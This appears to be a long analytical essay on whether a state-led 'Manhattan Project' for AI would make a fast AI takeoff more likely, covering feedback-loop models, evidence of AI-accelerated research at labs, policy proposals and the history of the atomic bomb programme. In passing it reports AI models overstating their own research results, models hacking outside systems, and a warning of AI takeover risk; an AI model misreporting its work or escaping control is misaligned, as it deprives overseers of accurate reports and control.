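# Would a Manhattan Project for AI Make a Fast Takeoff More or Less Likely?

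## What a fast takeoff is and how close AI is to one

A takeoff is the passage from AI that can do AI research as well as people to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A fast takeoff takes months or less, while a slow one takes several years or decades. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI companies now use their own models for a growing share of their research, so people can try to measure the effect Good described. His argument also matters for policy now, because some people want a government to take over AI development in one large, urgent programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. The effect of such a programme on a takeoff would depend on what drives a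 takeoff.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Takeoff need not start at the same time as AGI arrives. If an AI matched the best machine-learning researchers, takeoff would have begun even if the AI were still a poor lawyer or editor, because takeoff requires only skill at AI research.

### Arrival date, speed and lead

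The claim that a government programme would "speed up AI" can mean at least two things. Takeoff could start sooner, or it could take less time once it starts. A programme could bring the start forward from 2030 to 2028 and leave the length of takeoff unchanged, or even increase it.

The front-runner's lead is a separate quantity, the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current level. How much a lead matters depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Suppose one developer is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival follows the same path six months behind, and the front-runner's systems are somewhat better throughout. If takeoff lasts three months, the front-runner has superintelligence three months before the rival's takeoff even begins.

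In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues do not expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead. They also think that, if the companies manage to align their AIs, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months". These views are consistent if takeoff is quick, because even a short lead in time could then put the winner far ahead in capability.

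### How fast is fast?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard classes of takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom based the classes on how much people could do during the takeoff. Decades would leave time to build new institutions and learn by trial and error, while in a takeoff of hours everything would depend on preparations made beforehand. Usage has since changed, and a four-month takeoff is fast by the definition above but moderate by Bostrom's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a "fast takeoff" is likely while expecting the same thing.

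Bostrom's classes also leave it unclear when a takeoff begins. The AI Futures Project tried to fix this by defining milestones in the takeoff forecast that accompanied its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming side of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the intellectual work of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at that work, and the last is superintelligence in every field. Takeoff speed is then the time between two of these milestones. The group also defines a running measure, the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with humans working unaided. The multiplier is more useful at present because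 observers can estimate it before takeoff starts.

### The feedback loop

Why would progress speed up at all? The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it as the starting point for a series of richer ones. In its simplest form:

growth rate of software = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, which the economists measure by how little computing power ("compute") a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. By one such measure, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 took 1/700 of the training time in 2026 that it took in 2019. R is research input, which consists of people, AI systems doing research, and the compute for their experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work.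 The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement gets as the software improves, and k is a constant.

If research effort R is fixed, growth in software S slows, because S^(−β) shrinks as S rises. To keep the growth rate steady, R has to grow fast enough that λ times its growth rate equals β times the growth rate of S. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate, and so has AI so far.

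If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of better ones, so as a first approximation R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth accelerates with no outside help. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls toward zero.

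Whether r is above or below 1 does not by itself determine whether a fast takeoff happens. Suppose λ = 0.6 and software efficiency initially triples each year. The time it takes efficiency to double ten times, an improvement of about a thousandfold, depends at least as much on whether research input jumps when AI takes over the research as it does on r.

| r | Time for ten doublings, no initial jump | Time for ten doublings, after a tenfold jump in research input |
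|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.0 | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.2 | 4.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 2.0 | 2.7 years | 8 months |

These examples are illustrative, and nobody knows how many doublings separate a human-level AI researcher from superintelligence. Still, a loop with r at 0.8 and a large initial jump is faster than a self-sustaining loop with r at 1.2 and no jump, at least over this stretch. A government that added chips would raise R directly, so it could affect the speed without changing r.

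### What is r?

Nobody can observe r directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, which equals r when growth is steady. They take software efficiency to triple each year, and research staff and experimental compute to grow at about the same rate, which gives r ≈ 1. This is the dividing line, so a small change in the inputs would move the estimate to either side. Other estimates of software progress in their review range from 2.5-fold a year (for the main training stage of the largest models) to tenfold (for the whole process of building a model). With research effort held at their figure, these imply an r of about 0.8 and 2.1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a similarly wide range, 0.4 to 3.6, centred near 1.2. Ho and Whitfill, writing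 for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would do more to settle it than further argument.

Even a good measurement of r would not show whether acceleration can sustain itself, because the simple model assumes that research input rises one-for-one with software. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: r, the response of AI capability to better software, and the response of research effort to more capable AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put r at 1 and the response of capability to software at 6.5, so the response of research effort must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model one point higher on the index must make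 AI research more than about 15% more productive.

Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points. In a survey for another 2026 model, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If that figure is right and AI had no effect on their productivity at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so by their September estimate the loop had at most around 60% of the strength it needed. They add that the gain per point is probably rising, and an average over almost two years would hide a recent surge.

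Even if the loop passes the threshold, several things could weaken it later. One is a limited supply of chips, which AI research needs for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute. Two versions of its model gave opposite results from the same data. One implied that labour and compute are good substitutes, in which case a fixed stock of chips would not stop the loop. The other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they are complements, in which case a fixed stock might stop it.

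Progress may also come in spurts. If the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI can reduce only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost and further gains become small. Some components also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. And AI could become superb at optimising AI software, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Progress would then accelerate without reaching superintelligence as defined here.

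None of these objections seems decisive. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) review the possible bottlenecks in a short companion note with the same title as the economics paper. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### The evidence from inside the companies

The most direct evidence on the present pace comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving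 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

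For the feedback loop, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its size, because progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April of acceleration on three of four measures, and credited reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain what it saw at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of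 the *AI 2040* team, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace of capability progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' effective labour. Capability depends on software and training compute, so if only software progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. The easier discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that the increase today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

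The staff's twelvefold figure almost exactly matches the economists' threshold, which is how much productivity would have had to rise over the 16 points in their calculation for the loop to sustain itself. But the staff are describing newer internal models, which presumably score higher on the index, so the gain per point is smaller than the match suggests. Self-reports also tend to overstate a tool's benefits, and labour is only part of research effort. The loop looks closer to the threshold than it did in September, but nobody knows whether it has crossed it.

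Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards go with which dangers, has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. In an amended filing of November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's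 early-warning line.

OpenAI describes a similar trend but puts more emphasis on its unevenness. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. OpenAI's follow-up of November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", examines where the agents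 still fall short. They now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An assistant that fails at about half of such tasks can still save a lot of time if its work is quick to check, but it cannot run a laboratory.

### What the models cannot yet do alone

Epoch AI tested something closer to the ability that marks the start of takeoff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that asks models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could choose their own approach and ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer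 models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results aren't a fair comparison. The subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", refers to the models' tendency to overstate their results.

One technique is a small sample, but the outcome fits the argument of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies. It argues that agents have advanced on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that most evaluations consist of such tasks, while much of AI research does not. METR's doubling also concerns well-specified tasks. Measurement is becoming less reliable too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn about their own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

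METR's finding and Epoch's are compatible. AI can double the pace of a laboratory by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. Takeoff as defined here has not started, because AI cannot yet match people at every part of AI research. But some of the acceleration has already come, while people are still involved in the research, and that should make the jump at full automation smaller than if AI had gone from useless to superhuman at research in one step.

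Forecasts differ widely. Cotra notes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. His warning has no percentage attached and is about losing control, but it presupposes very capable AI soon. A simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* is slower, predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa published it in February, before the evidence from Anthropic, and might choose an earlier year today. Christiano's warning and Kwa's date mainly concern when AI becomes capable enough, so someone could accept either and still expect the takeoff that follows to last four months or four years.

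## What would count as a Manhattan Project for AI

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI do not all want the same thing. Martin and Halina observe in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that commentators have used the name for both military research and the AGI work of Google-owned DeepMind. According to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, although the racers were private companies. His department also used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project". In response, Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* favours a global effort to democratise and demilitarise technology.

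### Six features that can come apart

The wartime programme that built the atomic bomb had six features that matter here. The US government started it, and a single command ran it. It pooled the staff and factories of private companies with those of universities and the army. It cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Its leaders kept it secret even from the vice president. Its one urgent goal was to build a working bomb.

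A Manhattan-style project for AI is one that a state starts, that pools the country's AI resources under one command, and that aims to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Secrecy and heavy spending would probably come with it, but they aren't essential. A government that merged its country's AI developers would change the course of research even if it published everything and added no money. A wartime share of GDP is also a poor test today, because 0.4% of current US GDP is roughly $125 billion a year, and private companies already spend more than that on AI.

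Each feature could affect the speed of takeoff differently, and some could either speed it up or slow it down. Pooling gives one project more chips for experiments, which tends to speed up takeoff. A single command ends duplicated work, but also the competition that helps expose bad research bets. Secrecy keeps discoveries from rivals, but it can also keep the project's own researchers from learning what their colleagues have found. An urgent goal tempts people to skip safety checks. But a government that controls the country's only large project could order it to stop, whereas a company that stops its own work can't stop its competitors.

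The effect on takeoff also depends on when the government acts. Suppose one government spends five years paying for power stations and chip factories and leaves the companies alone. Takeoff would probably start sooner, but the programme wouldn't cause a jump in research input after that. Suppose another government does nothing until AI can do AI research, then merges the three largest developers within a month. Takeoff would start at the same time as it would have anyway, but one project would suddenly have far more chips just when extra chips speed up progress most. Newspapers could call either programme a Manhattan Project for AI, so we can't infer much about takeoff from the label alone.

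### The Commission's recommendation

The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024, in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners unanimously approved the report behind the list, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). The AGI programme is the first of 32 recommendations, but they are listed in the order of the report's chapters, not by priority.

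The Commission named two specific actions for Congress. The first is to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones, so an AI developer could get chips or electrical transformers sooner.

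The Commission gave no budget, date or lead agency, and it didn't say whether the companies would merge, who would command them, or what they would have to keep secret. Long contracts and priority ratings could support five competing companies as easily as one project, so Congress could carry out both actions in full without creating a Manhattan-style project.

The goal is unclear too. The Commission describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A programme could meet the first standard, which only requires matching people, at about the time a takeoff began. To meet the second, it would have to go through most of the takeoff.

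### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a state project in more detail earlier in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

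Aschenbrenner compares the government's role in his project to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't rule out the army employing the researchers, but the project wouldn't require it. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might set up a joint venture, which would in practice be a national security project. He points out that this would give private companies an unusually large role for such a powerful weapon, since companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. His project would have all six features of the original, with somewhat less secrecy. He wants Congress to know about it and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

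One reason Aschenbrenner gives for a government takeover is that a private company probably cannot stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protecting them would take guarded data centres, intensive vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and he argues that this need is almost enough by itself to require a government project. That inference seems hasty, because a government could supply guards, vetting and intelligence to several separate companies, although it would have more sites to protect.

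Another reason is the chain of command. Aschenbrenner argues that no democracy would let a CEO control the most powerful weapon in the world, and that courts, elections and military norms have a much longer record of restraining power than the governance rules of AI companies. But Gibbons notes that the US president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and that the heads of AI companies now make dangerous decisions in much the same way. Unless other institutions had a real say, a state project would only move that power from one office to another, which is presumably why Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved.

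His remaining argument, about safety, bears most directly on takeoff. Competing companies might all rush through the takeoff, because any that paused would fall behind. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead for safety work. But he also says that whoever runs the project will have to build AGI "fast". He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because their safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. In that scenario, a project with the same six features could lengthen or shorten the takeoff, depending on what the officials decide.

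### Lesser forms of state control

A government can influence AI development in many ways without running its own project. It can fund research or ask companies for voluntary promises. It can also impose security requirements, such as vetted staff and guarded buildings, without interfering in the research itself.

The government can also become a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, as Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recounts. That is small next to the double-digit billions of dollars a company like OpenAI was burning through at the time. A contract of that size can persuade a company to adapt its models for the military but is unlikely to change its research plans.

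The government could also own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that it should own half of each large one. Senior officials in the Trump administration have reportedly held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

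The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more direct power by letting him require companies to accept defence orders and prioritise them. The DX rating is based on this law. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic during a contract dispute in early 2026. Full nationalisation goes further, because the state owns the companies and can direct their research.

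These options are not ranked by how much they would affect takeoff. If a government owned half of every AI company but only collected dividends, research would go on much as before. A joint venture like Aschenbrenner's could put all the country's leading researchers under one command while leaving every share in private hands. A state might also nationalise the companies to slow them down, which would be close to the opposite of a Manhattan Project.

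### The dispute over nationalisation

The debate over public ownership intensified in 2026. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few untrustworthy owners, and much of his evidence comes from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who continues to work on AI, put the chance that it kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic is also promoting a draft bill under which, in Ackerman's account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

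Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' warnings are sincere or a way to make their products sound powerful to investors. Ackerman thinks the public should take the technology away from the companies either way. He argues that if the warnings are sincere, the companies are imposing a risk on everyone that nobody else agreed to, and if not, they are deceiving the public. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or the companies' owners rule.

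Some readers took the column for a bailout, because a government that nationalises a company normally pays for it. One mentioned the large sums that France paid to industry in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the act's powers to requisition property expired in 1953. Congress would need to pass a new law, and the government would still have to pay the owners. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), so half of OpenAI alone would cost about $700 billion.

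Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. His main argument is that markets are a process of discovery, in which firms try different ideas and competition shows which work. A government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop before anyone could know the right choices. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulations can deal with the problems of AI with less harm to innovation and freedom.

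The discovery argument is serious as long as nobody knows which line of research leads to AGI. It is weaker against a passive shareholding, since a government that only collects dividends doesn't have to make technical choices. Competition can show which products people will pay for, but it doesn't resolve Ackerman's worry about risk, because a company that risks other people's lives doesn't suffer most of the harm if things go wrong. Thierer's case therefore depends on regulators being able to control that risk, which would require them to keep up with a technology that may soon move much faster than they do.

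Thierer and Ackerman disagree mainly about power and prosperity. If Thierer is right, nationalisation would make AI progress stagnate, which he considers a drawback. Someone who fears a fast takeoff could accept his whole account and favour nationalisation for that very reason. Ackerman's reasons for taking AI from its owners are not reasons for the state to build it faster.

### Is a state project inevitable?

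Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that there will be a state project, whether or not it would be good. He thinks a government that understands what superintelligence means for war will not leave it to a start-up. He expects a shift like the one in the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing COVID to shutting down the country within a few weeks.

This argument seems to prove too much. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private suppliers. They protect their advantage by keeping the last steps of production secret, such as how to build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their supply chain. If a general AI model becomes a weapon only after the military adds secret data and special tools, the government can guard those and buy the model like any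 other customer.

The main question is whether it is harder to train a leading model or to build tools around it. Training takes a huge number of chips, whereas small teams have often built effective tools around existing models within months. A rival that stole the model would therefore have most of what it needed, and guarding the tools would achieve little. The comparison with electricity also becomes weaker as AI improves, because a model that can write software can build many of the tools itself. Heavy state involvement is therefore likely in the long run, though it could mean strict security rather than a merger.

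A state project could also fail to happen because officials notice too late, when capable models and the chips to run them have spread too widely for one programme to bring together. Slashdot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has an interest in the answer, said nationalisation does not "seem super likely on the current trajectory", although he considers a close partnership with governments very important.

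### What the United States has now

Of existing programmes, the Genesis Mission has the strongest official claim to being a Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is led by the Department of Energy, which inherited the bomb programme's laboratories. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. To do this, the department is connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets in a single platform (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025).

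The programme supported 297 projects in its first year. In October 2026 the department announced twelve second-phase awards totalling $159 million, listed in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a detailed simulation of a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures to help engineer hardier crops, and a third will design microchips that survive extreme cold and radiation. These projects apply AI to science, and none of them is intended to build AGI.

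Genesis's funding is also far below wartime scale. One call for proposals in 2026 offered $293 million, which is less than 1% of what a year at the bomb programme's peak share of GDP would cost today. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies have pledged a larger sum, $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its competitor AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These pledges pool some resources, but the companies are lending scientists some computing time while keeping the AGI work for themselves, whereas a Manhattan-style project would have them give up their best chips and researchers to the state's effort to build AGI.

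The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less like a Manhattan Project than its name suggests, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026, promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Basu.

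The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and all development stays with the companies.

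The accord is also weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would push Washington towards a state project. In 2026 OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems, and the accord came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Washington responded by asking the industry to regulate itself. The evidence is weak because his forecast runs until 2028 and the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". The director of national intelligence also chairs the task force, which may matter because it gives the security services a regular place in talks with the companies.

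| Feature | Commission's proposal | Aschenbrenner's Project | Genesis Mission | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government starts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One command over AI developers | Unspecified | Yes | No | No |
| Pooled private resources | Unspecified | Yes, by merger | Some tools and computing credits | No |
| Wartime spending | Unspecified | Yes, trillions of dollars | No | No |
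| Secrecy | Unspecified | Yes, but Congress knows | Little | No new secrecy |
| Main goal | Reach AGI first | Reach superintelligence first | Double scientific productivity | Safety controls at each company |

By this test, the United States has no publicly known Manhattan-style project. Genesis has a government sponsor and a little pooling, while the accord has only a government sponsor. Neither puts the AI developers under one command or gives them the goal of reaching AGI first. The companies already have that goal but pursue it separately.

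## What past state programmes show about speed

People who expect a state to reach AGI quickly usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb on 28 December 1942, and the United States tested one on 16 July 1945, about two and a half years later. It was thousands of times as powerful as any earlier bomb. A crash programme followed by a sudden jump in capability looks a lot like a fast takeoff, but that sequence alone does not show that the programme caused the jump.

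### From a calculation to an army project

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible, but few physicists expected an atomic bomb soon. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The US government first funded the research in February 1940, with $6,000.

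Much of the doubt was about how much uranium a bomb would need. Only uranium-235 looked suitable, and it makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so ordinary chemistry could not separate it. A bomb that needed tonnes of it would have been hopeless. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated at almost no cost that between one and ten kilograms might be enough. After that, the main problem was producing a few kilograms of uranium-235.

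Frisch and Peierls's calculation took a long time to have any effect in Washington. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, credits a British committee's report of July 1941 with turning the American effort around. Building on the calculation, the committee expected that a ten-kilogram bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry it. The report came sixteen months after the calculation, and more money would not have removed that delay, because officials first had to believe the result.

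The army joined the bomb project in the summer of 1942 to build the factories. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Leslie Groves, soon to be a general, took overall command on 17 September. Within two days he had moved to acquire the land and obtained a higher priority for the project's materials. This is a fairly clear example of authority speeding up a project, since neither the physics nor the budget had changed in those two days.

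### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to a comparison written for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The original estimate was $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. More than 90% of the money went on factories and producing bomb material, and less than 3% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

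The workforce had the same imbalance. Most people on the project built or ran plants, and many did not know what the plants were for. The usual figure of 125,000 people is the peak, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), which puts total hires at more than 600,000. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 people over five years.

The money also let Groves and the scientists pursue several methods at once. In May 1942 they had four ways to make bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium by pushing uranium gas through a porous barrier, spinning it in centrifuges, or bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth used a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that also fissions. The committee in charge couldn't identify a front-runner, so it recommended all four.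 In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge and moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

This haste caused problems. The first magnetic separators leaked, shook out of line and short-circuited, and Groves had to shut them down in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April, four months late. Meanwhile, workers were building an enormous gaseous diffusion plant for which nobody had yet made a usable barrier. A pilot plant would have exposed some of these faults earlier, but building one would also have taken time, so skipping it wasn't obviously a mistake.

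Help came from outside the project. In 1940 the government's uranium committee had considered and set aside another method, which used heat to separate the two kinds of uranium in tall pipes. The physicist Philip Abelson continued to develop it for the navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Groves about Abelson's progress, and Groves ordered a plant with more than twenty times as many pipes as Abelson's. By early 1945 the methods that had competed for money were working in sequence, with one plant's slightly enriched uranium feeding the next. The single command could copy Abelson's plant very quickly, but it was the navy that had continued work on the method.

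Plutonium caused the worst scare. The designers had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of it into another. But reactor-made plutonium contains plutonium-240, an isotope that fissions spontaneously, and the stray neutrons would have started the chain reaction too early and melted the pieces before they met. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, and measurements on the first reactor-made samples confirmed it. On 17 July 1944 the project abandoned the plutonium gun. That left only implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium detonate together and squeeze it inwards. A small group had been working on this at low priority since 1943. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it, and the test in the New Mexico desert succeeded on 16 July 1945.

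Even with more money, the Manhattan Project's designers could not have known in 1942 that the plutonium gun design would fail, because they had no reactor-made plutonium to measure. But funding allowed the project to build a reactor early, so they found the problem early. A crash programme may gain much of its speed by discovering its mistakes sooner.

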